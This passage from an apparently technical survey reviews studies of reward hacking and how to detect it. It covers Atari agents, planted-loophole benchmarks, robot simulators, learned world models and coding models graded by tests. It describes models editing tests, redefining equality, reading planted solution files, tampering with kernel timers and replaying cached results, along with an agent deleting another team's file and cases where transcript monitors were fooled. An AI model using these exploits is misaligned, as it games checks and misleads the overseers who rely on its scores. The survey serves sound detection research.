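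Looking for low variation in scores would pick out the wrong policies in these data. Nine of the twelve Q\*bert policies got exactly the same score in all 30 evaluations, while the policy with the bug had by far the largest spread. A large spread isn't a sign of exploitation either, because the standard deviation of the best Breakout run (158) was also larger than its average.

A check for repeated states might also have missed the bug, since the agent hopped between platforms in what looked like a random order. It would have caught a different Q\*bert policy, which repeatedly sacrificed a life to kill an enemy, each time earning enough points for a new life. That trick follows the rules of the game, so whether it counts as exploitation depends on what the designer wanted.

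The comparison between the two algorithms was controlled, but the bug appeared in only one run, so the evidence about which statistics would have flagged it is still anecdotal.

### A learned reward in place of the game score

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) makes a more direct comparison. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program used the real score to choose the better clip in each pair. It normally kept labelling new pairs throughout training, up to 6,800 comparisons in total.

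The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained new agents against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the real score fell, the same divergence between proxy and true scores as in text.

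Exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. With continued labelling, the real score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily, probably because the annotator can mark an exploit as bad once it becomes common in the agent's play. This comparison is the clearest controlled result among the older game studies, although the published curves show only one training run per game.

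An observer needs the real score to see the divergence, but could check without it whether the predicted rewards were abnormal, because Ibarz and colleagues had scaled the reward model to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 on the labelled clips. They did not test this check as a detector. It would probably share the weakness of the quartile rule, since an agent that really plays much better than the play in the labelled clips should also receive unusually high predictions.

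In Pong and Breakout, human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. The game score is an imperfect reference evaluator here because it measures something other than what the annotators were trying to teach.

### Loopholes planted on purpose

In all these cases, someone had to notice the exploit. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the loopholes themselves. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, consists of 21 text games such as Wordle, Sudoku, Battleship and price negotiations. The language model playing a game also has access to a simulated file system that contains the loopholes, and a program records each time the model uses one.

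Twelve models played each game in five sessions of three consecutive games. Each rate below is the share of sessions in which a model used the loophole at least once.

| Planted loophole | Games | Average rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | 11 | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| A file revealing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
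| A file that can alter what the opponent reads | 8 | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Average rates across the four types ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one type is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Across the twelve models, the correlation between using solution files and using bugs is about 0.01. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for bugs but by far the highest for altering what the opponent reads. Rates also varied widely between games with the same type of loophole, partly because some bugs are easier to find and use than others. Small differences could easily be due to chance, since each model's rate for bugs comes from only 25 sessions.

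Roth and colleagues also ran controlled experiments with five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle. They made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. Most models used loopholes more often as the difficulty increased. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate, but not to zero. In Wordle, hiding the solution file more thoroughly also lowered the rate. Because the rate varies with the difficulty of the task, a detector's precision would vary with it too.

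In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the loophole, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this addictive. A simpler explanation is that a model that already knows where the file is can use it again with little effort. Either way, repetition across games is a possible sign of exploitation, like the repeated states in the boat race.

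The score often doesn't show whether a model exploited a loophole in these games, because a win counts the same however the model achieves it. Reading the solution raised the win rate reliably, but the bugs helped only in some games. The number of moves can be more revealing. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 legal moves, or 127 for seven disks, and the planted bug allows a solution in far fewer. An observer who doesn't know about the bug can still be certain from a shorter solution that the model broke the rules. This check is like comparing a boat-race score with the highest score possible for finishing the race, and it gives no false alarms as long as the limit is correct.

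The labels show exactly what a model did, but not why. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the model was only looking around, and the standard instructions did not forbid reading other files. Some of the recorded cases are therefore attempts or accidents. The labels could still be used to measure a statistical detector's recall and false alarm rate. Roth and colleagues measured how often models used the loopholes but did not test such a detector.

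Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again, along with four newer models. They planted files containing the solutions and the tests. The recorded rates are a lower bound, because a model may also find loopholes that nobody planted. Models again used the loopholes more on harder tasks, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the games, because the researchers sorted existing tasks by how long models took instead of changing the difficulty themselves.

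In the terminal tasks, half of the first uses of the exploit came within the first quarter of a run, whereas in the Wordle experiment they often came only after several complete games. A monitor that used a model's early behaviour as its honest baseline could work in Wordle but would often fail in the terminal tasks, because the baseline would already include the exploit.

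## Robotics: policies that succeed only in the simulator

A robot simulator stands in for a physical machine, because training on hardware is slow and expensive and wears out the robot. This differs from a video game, where the program defines the game, so points awarded by a bug are real points. The simulator is part of the evaluator, because it computes what each action does and the reward depends on the result. The proxy score is the return (the total reward over an episode) in simulation, and the true objective is the return on the real robot.

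Every simulator simplifies physics by advancing time in small steps, using estimates of friction and motor delay, and handling contact between bodies with special code. If a policy moves in a way that the simulator models incorrectly, it can collect reward that no real robot could earn, and training reinforces that movement just as it would a real skill.

### Free energy and a fake grasp

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. Karl Sims's virtual swimmers exploited his simulator's simple approximation of motion, which became inaccurate at high speed. By twitching small body parts, they gained energy from nowhere. A later simulator for soft robots used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the robots until their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The collision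 code then pushed the cells back out, and the robots vibrated across the floor.

In two other cases, an implausible score was the first warning. Some creatures bred for jumping improved their scores nearly tenfold by toppling over in a way that produced a false height measurement. A controller for stopping aircraft on a carrier reached a near-perfect score almost immediately, because it applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero.

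An apparently impossible score can also be legitimate. Researchers assumed that a six-legged robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, until a simulated one flipped over and walked on its elbows. Limits in robotics are often guesses, unlike the proven minimum number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the stories don't show how common exploitation is.

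The flaw can also be in how the evaluator sees the robot. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects using people's choices between pairs of video clips. It instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

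### The gap between simulation and reality

The most direct check for simulator exploitation is to run the same policies on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room in 3D and tested nine navigation policies in both the room and its simulated copy, with 405 runs in each. They scored each run by SPL, which is 0 for a failure and up to 1 for a success, depending on how close the path was to the shortest one.

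The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. The simulator also measured each step as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall. Policies learned to take shortcuts this way. The table gives each policy's average success weighted by path length (SPL).

| Trained with sliding | Sensor | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off | Real robot |
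|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Depth | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| yes | Estimated depth | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| yes | Colour camera | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| no | Depth, less motor noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| no | Depth, more motor noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| no | Estimated depth, less noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| no | Estimated depth, more noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| no | Colour camera, less noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
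| no | Colour camera, more noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With sliding on, the correlation between simulated and real success rates across the nine policies was only 0.18, partly because nearly all of them succeeded almost every time in simulation, leaving little variation to correlate. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues searched 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise for the highest correlation on these same nine policies.

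The gap between simulation and reality is a poor sign of exploitation in these data. With sliding on, the simulator overstated SPL by an average of 0.16 for policies trained with sliding and 0.08 for the others, but the largest gap, 0.25, was for a policy trained without sliding. All three policies trained with sliding did reasonably well in the real world, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously" there. Among the policies with a colour camera, the one trained with sliding clearly beat both trained without it in the real world. The policies trained with sliding also trained without motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

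Measuring this gap took 40 hours of robot time, and it fails the blindness test because it uses the real runs, which are the true objective. Turning sliding off in the simulator needs no robot. In a set of scanned homes and offices, this lowered SPL by 0.24 to 0.31 for the policies trained with sliding and by 0.09 to 0.25 for the others. When each policy trained with sliding is paired with each of the others, it has the larger drop in 17 of the 18 pairs, an AUROC of 0.94. In the simulated copy of the laboratory, it has the larger drop in only 11 of 18. The test also requires knowing about the flaw, which was easy to overlook because sliding was a common default. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists four simulators that had it on by default.

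### Simulation optimization bias

A developer who doesn't know where the simulator is wrong can use domain randomization, which trains a policy in many simulated worlds with different masses, friction and delays. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) examine how much a policy's return on a finite set of such worlds overstates the return it would get in new ones.

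Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in a world with physical parameters ξ. The average over n sampled worlds is

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · Σ J(θ, ξᵢ)

and the simulation optimization bias is

b = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)]

The first term is the best return an optimizer can find on the sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best average return any single policy can achieve over all worlds. The bias is never negative, because the optimizer can always choose the policy that is best overall. It is often positive, because another policy happens to fit some samples better.

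Suppose that floors are slippery or rough with equal probability, and only three policies exist.

| Policy | Slippery floor | Rough floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 85 | 85 | 85 |

An optimizer that samples one floor chooses A or B, with an estimated return of 100. The best achievable average is 85, so the bias is 15. The bias falls to 7.5 with two sampled floors and to 5 with three.

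This is selection among noisy scores, as with reward models, but here the noise comes from the choice of simulated worlds. Testing in new worlds removes the resulting bias, so the bias is a form of overfitting to noise. But if a developer trains and tests in a single world, the noise never changes and behaves like a permanent flaw.

Muratore and colleagues can't compute the bias directly, because they don't know the best possible policy. They estimate a related quantity, the optimality gap, which is how much less the current policy earns than the best policy would. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

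1. Train a candidate policy on a set of sampled worlds, initially five.
2. Draw fresh worlds and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate. Repeat this 20 times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in that reference policy's worlds, with identical starting positions and noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference policy's.
4. If a difference is negative, try the other reference policies in that world. If none beats the candidate, count the difference as zero.
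5. Compute a 95% upper confidence bound on the average difference by resampling the differences 1,000 times.
6. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, repeat with more worlds.

Suppose the candidate in the floor example is A. A reference policy trained on one new floor earns 100 there, while A earns 100 or 60, so the average difference is 20. A's true optimality gap is 5, and the other 15 is bias. If the optimizer finds the best policy for each sample, the estimate exceeds the true gap in expectation by exactly the bias, which makes the stopping rule cautious. In practice, reinforcement learning often misses the best policy, and a weak reference policy can make the candidate look better than it is.

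Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two small machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. The final bound was 46.42 units of return for the ball, below the threshold of 50, and 55.14 for the pole, below the threshold of 60. Policies from a standard algorithm trained in a single simulated world solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Most policies trained with domain randomization worked.

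These results support randomization more than the estimator, because a method that randomizes without SPOTA's stopping rule also transferred in most cases. The estimator also can't detect an error that all the simulated worlds share, such as faulty contact code, because the reference policies benefit from it too. Muratore and colleagues state that their method assumes the real world lies within the range of simulated ones. That assumption may have failed on the cart, where every policy did worse than expected. The researchers suspect a worn plastic gear that the simulator did not model.

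### Changing the physics after training

An easier test is to run the finished policy, without retraining it, in a simulator with slightly different friction, mass or delay, and see whether the return collapses. A collapse suggests that the policy depends on details that the real robot may not share. The Evaluator Stress Test, described in a later section, also uses controlled changes to check for exploitation.

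Muratore and colleagues ran their policies 360 times at each setting. The policies trained in one simulated world were less robust than the others to changes in ball mass, friction and action delay. All the policies were equally insensitive to the radius of a motor gear in the cart, so testing that parameter alone would not have predicted the failures on the real machine.

A skill that exploits no simulator error can also fail this test if it is sensitive to small changes. Once an 18-centimetre pole starts to fall, its lean doubles about every 0.08 seconds, so a controller tuned for an immediate response may drop the pole if the motor reacts 0.05 seconds late. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that evolved on a physical chip, with no simulator to exploit. It correctly distinguished two signals at the laboratory's temperature, but a small temperature change would have made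 it fail.

The fake grasp would probably pass a test that makes the object heavier or smoother. Those changes can make a real grasp slip, but a gripper that merely blocks the camera's view of the object would look the same. Moving the camera would expose the fake grasp, because a perturbation reveals an exploit only if it affects something the exploit depends on.

Changing the simulator's numerical settings avoids part of the problem. A legitimate policy may depend on friction, which is a property of the world, but the length of a simulation time step has no physical counterpart, and shortening it should bring the simulation closer to reality. With a shorter step, the vibrating soft robots would lose their source of energy, while a delicate but legitimate skill should mostly survive if the policy still acts at the same rate. None of these studies measured how well this test separates exploits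 from legitimate skills.

### Simulators learned from video

Many recent systems replace hand-written physics with a world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. A second network judges whether the predicted video shows success, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on those judgments. Each prediction becomes input for the next, so errors accumulate. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a fixed model fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after training has changed it, so optimization makes the evaluator less reliable.

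Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how well such models recognize failure. They altered successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran each altered version to check whether it still worked. On one set of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation, a publicly released model gave a success-like value to 79% of 484 verified failures. Its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.497, no better than guessing. A likely cause is that the training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, a problem described in both *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *WorldGuide* (2026).

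Further training on the altered demonstrations reduced the 79% to 30% and raised the AUROC to 0.743. However, the retrained model wrongly classed 38% of successes as failures, compared with 31% for the released model. On a set of longer tasks, it gave a success-like value to only 2.5% of failures, but it also classed 99.4% of successes as failures, so the low figure for failures doesn't show that the model was accurate.

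Xu and colleagues also tested the repair on a real robot arm that picks up a cup. By an automatic measure, the world model wrongly predicted success for 27 of 30 failures before the repair and 10 of 30 after it. Human raters, who judged half of these cases, saw fewer false successes both before and after the repair. The 30 cases come from two evaluations with ten demonstrations on one robot. The results show that the world model has an exploitable flaw, but no policy was trained against the model in this test.

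In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies inside world models. Their method starts many imagined episodes near the critical moments of a task, so errors have less time to accumulate, and updates the world model with data from the improved policy. The table gives success rates outside the world model. The LIBERO column is for policies that began with one demonstration per task, and each robot column covers 90 trials.

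| Training | LIBERO (simulated) | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

The earlier method did not improve success on LIBERO's longest tasks, and its gain on the Piper arm was three extra successes in 90 trials, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues attribute such weak gains to policies exploiting errors in the world model. This is plausible, but low final success doesn't prove it, because a policy can also learn little from poor predictions. Stronger evidence would be success that keeps rising in the world model while real success stalls.

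Imagined episodes may also contain warning signs. *WoVR+* (2026) reports that jittery exploratory movements make false successes worse, so smoothness might be worth monitoring. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to score how unreliable an imagined episode is, using signs such as inconsistent depth, and lowers the reward for less reliable episodes. This improved results on LIBERO, but LIBERO is a hand-written simulator, so the result shows transfer from one simulator to another. The method's value on real robots is largely unknown.

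### Vision-language models as judges

A robot can also learn from rewards that a vision-language model assigns based on whether a video of the attempt shows success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm this way to fit a nut onto a peg. Across five training runs, the model's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often assigned rewards too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

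In a task of moving a can, the model recognized every success in clips from three demonstrations but also accepted 26.1% of the clips in which the task was unfinished. That error rate is serious when real successes are rare. If an untrained policy succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts and the same rates apply, the model rewards all 20 successes and about 256 failures, so about 93% of the rewards reinforce failure. The model can accept a larger share of failures as the policy learns which behavior it rewards.

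Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the task instruction until the judge made fewer mistakes on the demonstrations. False positives fell to zero, while the judge still recognized 68.8% of successes. These figures come from the same clips that guided the rewriting, so they overstate how well the judge would do on new ones. The clips also show skilled demonstrations cut short, which may look quite different from a policy exploiting the judge.

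The better test is whether policies improve, and they did in several simulated tasks and one real one. A real arm learning to put a lid on a pot reached about the same success rate as with a hand-written reward, and a 20% higher rate than with the original instruction after around 100 episodes. This result comes from one task and three training runs. Neither this experiment nor the other real-robot tests labelled which policies exploited the evaluator, so they can't be used to calculate a detector's recall or false alarm rate on physical robots.

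## Code graded by tests: pass rates, impossible results and sudden onset

The usual evaluator for code is a test suite, a list of checks that each run the program on one input and compare the result with the expected output. Developers who train coding models often give a reward of 1 if the program passes every check and 0 if it fails any. A test suite runs the real program, so it avoids the physics errors that a robot simulator can have. But it covers only some inputs, so a function that should recognize prime numbers will pass checks on 7, 8 and 9 if it stores those three answers. The test suite also often sits among files the model can read or edit.

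A developer can easily confirm this kind of exploitation by keeping a second set of tests hidden and using it as a reference evaluator. Detecting it from the rewards alone is harder than in games, because a log of ones and zeros contains little information.

### What a pass rate hides

Let X be the reward for one attempt, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, X² always equals X, so the mean of X² is also p. The variance is therefore

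Var(X) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The same argument works for every higher power of X, so p fixes the whole distribution.

Suppose a model passes 20% of its tasks early in training and 90% later. It may have learned to solve the extra tasks, or it may still solve only 20% and exploit the tests on another 70%. In both cases, a log of 1,000 later attempts contains about 900 ones and 100 zeros, and the variance of the reward falls from 0.16 to 0.09. No statistic of the reward distribution can distinguish the two cases, however long the log is.

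The quartile rule for outliers is useless for pass/fail results. At a pass rate of 0.2, both quartiles are 0, so the rule flags every pass as an extreme outlier. At 0.9, both quartiles are 1, so the rule cannot flag any pass.

Some information remains if the observer knows which attempts belong to which task. Let pᵢ be the pass rate on task i, with equally many attempts at each task. The total variance then splits into two parts:

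p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

An honest model might pass 80% of the tasks every time and the other 20% half the time. Its overall pass rate is 0.9, with a variance of 0.05 within tasks and 0.04 between them. A model using a loophole that works 90% of the time on every task has the same pass rate, but all 0.09 of the variance is within tasks. Measuring this difference requires several attempts at each task, which training algorithms such as GRPO produce anyway. But an honest model that finds all the tasks equally easy would show the same pattern, so the pattern is only a reason to investigate further.

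Results for individual checks can also help detect exploitation. A genuine but incomplete solution usually passes some checks the model hasn't seen, while a program that has memorized the visible examples may pass none of them.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A pass is hard to interpret because a program can pass through either honest work or exploiting the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) ruled out honest passes by altering the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In the one-off version, one test requires a wrong value, for example that f(2) is 5 when the specification implies 4. In the conflicting version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The models were told to put the specification above the tests, so every pass means that the program violated its specification.

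Each version has 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. A language model wrote the altered tests. For the software repairs, the researchers checked that both the original correct solution and an empty change failed the new tests. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two passed. They could not run this check on the contest problems, which had no standard solutions, so a few of those may be solvable.

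GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. The models edited the tests, recognized particular test inputs, redefined comparison so that it always succeeded, or kept a hidden count so that the same call gave different answers. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their exploits, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. An alarm on edited test files would therefore catch most exploits by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss many by GPT-5 and o3. Checking for passes on impossible tasks would reveal all four methods.

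This signature does very well on two of the three tests, separation and blindness, because an honest program can almost never trigger it and the observer needs only the log of passes. It is weaker on transfer because, although it works wherever someone can construct an impossible task, that person must understand the task well enough to rule out every honest solution.

Impossible tasks show how a model behaves on those tasks, but not which of its ordinary passes are exploits. Developers could mix such tasks into training or testing. If a model exploits 2% of them, 100 tasks have an 87% chance of revealing at least one exploit. The exploit rate on impossible tasks probably overstates the rate on ordinary tasks, where the model can often succeed honestly. It could also be an underestimate if the model recognizes the planted tasks as a test.

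The rate depends heavily on the conditions:

- A strict prompt, telling the model to stop and explain if a test was flawed, reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting software repairs, strict wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%.
- An option to hand the task to a person cut GPT-5's rate on those repairs further, from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
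- Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.
- Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models then also did worse on the original tasks.

Roth and colleagues later ran ImpossibleBench on four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and found rates of 78–100%. Because the prompt affects these rates so much, they aren't good evidence of a trend.

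Models exploited the impossible version of a task more often when the original task was easier. In the command-line tasks with planted solutions, described in the section on games, they exploited harder tasks more. A plausible reason is that the command-line tasks can also be solved honestly, and models turn to the exploit more as honest solutions get harder to find. Impossible tasks have no honest solution, so difficulty mostly affects how easily the model can navigate the code. A detector that expects more exploits on harder tasks would therefore work on the command-line tasks but mislead on the impossible ones.

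Impossible tasks also provide reliable labels for testing other detectors. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of the exploits, and these monitors caught 86–89% of exploits on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one missed case, the model was supposed to replace an outdated setting but wrote code that still gave it priority. The monitor accepted the model's explanation that this preserved backward compatibility. The false alarm rate is unclear because most of the flagged transcripts that the researchers checked from the ordinary tasks were also real exploits.

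### Programs faster than the hardware allows

Some programming tasks have a wider range of scores. In one common task, a model writes a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, and the evaluator checks the kernel's output and measures how much faster it runs than a reference program. The reward distribution is informative again for these tasks, and there is a physical limit to how fast a kernel can run.

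Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works out such a limit for multiplying two large matrices on an Nvidia H100 processor:

1. The multiplication needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations. At the chip's peak of about 990 trillion per second, these take at least 0.138 milliseconds.
2. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.
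3. The two can overlap, so the limit is the larger number, 0.138 milliseconds.

A measured time below the chip's theoretical minimum means something is wrong, though it could be an honest measurement error. That minimum assumes perfect use of the chip, and real programs usually take longer, so an exploit can produce an impressive but false speed-up without going below it.

The size of a speed-up is a much poorer guide to exploitation than whether the code appears to run faster than the hardware allows. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speed-ups that sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because the timing program reused its inputs, so a kernel could store its first answer and return it again. The paper also lists speed-ups of 125–148 times for one group of finished kernels, and honest improvements can look this large when the reference program is slow.

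Smaller speed-ups are even weaker evidence of exploitation. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) had two language models audit 453 kernels that still beat the reference under a stricter protocol, and it counts only four as genuine exploits. Flagging every speed-up would therefore have produced 449 false alarms. The stricter protocol had probably already removed other exploits, so the share of exploits would be higher without it.

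An exploit may also produce no speed-up. During training for *Kevin* (2025), a model that writes kernels, some answers copied the reference program, so they earned the reward for a correct answer and ran at exactly the reference speed.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, using run-time tests and a language model that read the code. The most common exploit, with 259 cases, was calculating at lower precision than the task required. This makes a program faster on the same chip, but often by a believable amount, so a speed limit might miss it. In another 134 cases programs tampered with the timer, in 100 they did their work where the timer did not measure it, and in 67 they replayed stored results. These three exploits can produce impossible times, but don't always. The published breakdown doesn't show how many of the 589 submissions beat the hardware limit,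 so the share that a speed-limit alarm would have caught is unknown.

### Planted files and current rates

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* also measured how warnings affect exploitation. Each of its command-line tasks includes a folder of planted solutions and tests. Roth and colleagues ran each of the five models at five warning levels, for 2,225 runs in total. The table shows the share of completed runs in which a model accessed a planted file.

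| Model | No warning | Warned of some vulnerability | Warned of an information leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

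Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because developers can ask a model not to cheat but rarely know which loophole it will find. This general request roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate went up, but with fewer than 90 runs per cell, the increase could be due to chance.

The "no warning" column is harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as an instruction to stay out, but it only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The benchmark counts this as a hack, although a user who read the report would know what had happened.

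Exploitation rates also depend on which loophole a benchmark contains. The four models that exploited 78–100% of the impossible tasks exploited at most 2% of the tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on the impossible tasks.

The most current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

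The scenarios extend beyond code tests and beyond exploitation that raises a score. In one, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using.

Differences this large change the share of any detector's alarms that are correct. With the 80% recall and 5% false alarm rate from the earlier example, about 11% of alarms would be correct for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 96% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even for a single model, the share is uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the share of correct alarms would be 16% at the low end and 58% at the high end.

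### How suddenly exploitation takes over

During training, the observer can also follow the pass rate over time. *SimHack*, by Deng and colleagues, has the largest set of training runs for studying this, with 325 runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit the loophole.

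The runs use two loopholes. The first lets the model supply its own test function, and the evaluator accepts the result. In the second, the evaluator checks only the examples printed in the problem, so a program can pass by storing their answers. Compiling earns 0.5 points, and passing either the full tests or the flawed check earns 3 more, so a correct solution and a successful exploit both earn 3.5.

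The researchers label exploits with the full tests, so their onset measure fails the blindness test. For the first loophole, the label also includes failed attempts and correct solutions that come with an overly lenient test function, so the share of answers labeled as exploits is somewhat higher than the share that earned an undeserved reward.

SimHack is also the name of their simulator, which forecasts onset before a full training run. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each step it does the following:

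1. It draws a batch of answers from these probabilities.
2. It scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, using effects learned from real runs. Rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

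The 11.3% average includes one recipe with a low learning rate, for which both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the researchers set onset to the last training step. Without this recipe, the simulator still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%.

The starting rate of exploitation did not determine onset. With the second loophole, many early answers used a mistaken algorithm that happened to pass the printed examples, and obvious memorization was much rarer, yet memorization came to dominate. More answers per problem led to earlier onset, probably because the model found the rare exploit sooner. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier onset, perhaps because correct answers were too rare on the later, harder problems to compete with the exploit. Four problem orders chosen with the simulator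 delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

The 11.3% figure comes from eight recipes, all of which use the first loophole. The second loophole has only 20 runs, with one recipe for each model size, and no published error figure. The runs for both loopholes also use the same pool of problems, model family and training algorithm. The accuracy of the forecasts is therefore evidence about new recipes for a known loophole, but very little evidence about new loopholes.

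The general shape of the curve, a slow start followed by a rapid rise, probably is common, because it follows from how such training works. Take a simplified model in which one behaviour, with probability p, always earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, p, and divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, the average push on the log-odds of the behaviour is then proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and p itself changes in proportion to

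(p(1 − p))^1.5

The formula's value is about 127 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. A behaviour can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become common. The formula is the same whether or not the behaviour is an exploit, so a sudden rise fails the separation test, as it did in the Atari games.

The timing and steepness of the rise vary more from case to case. For example, among the planted judge biases, the three-part layout spread far more slowly than the favoured words.

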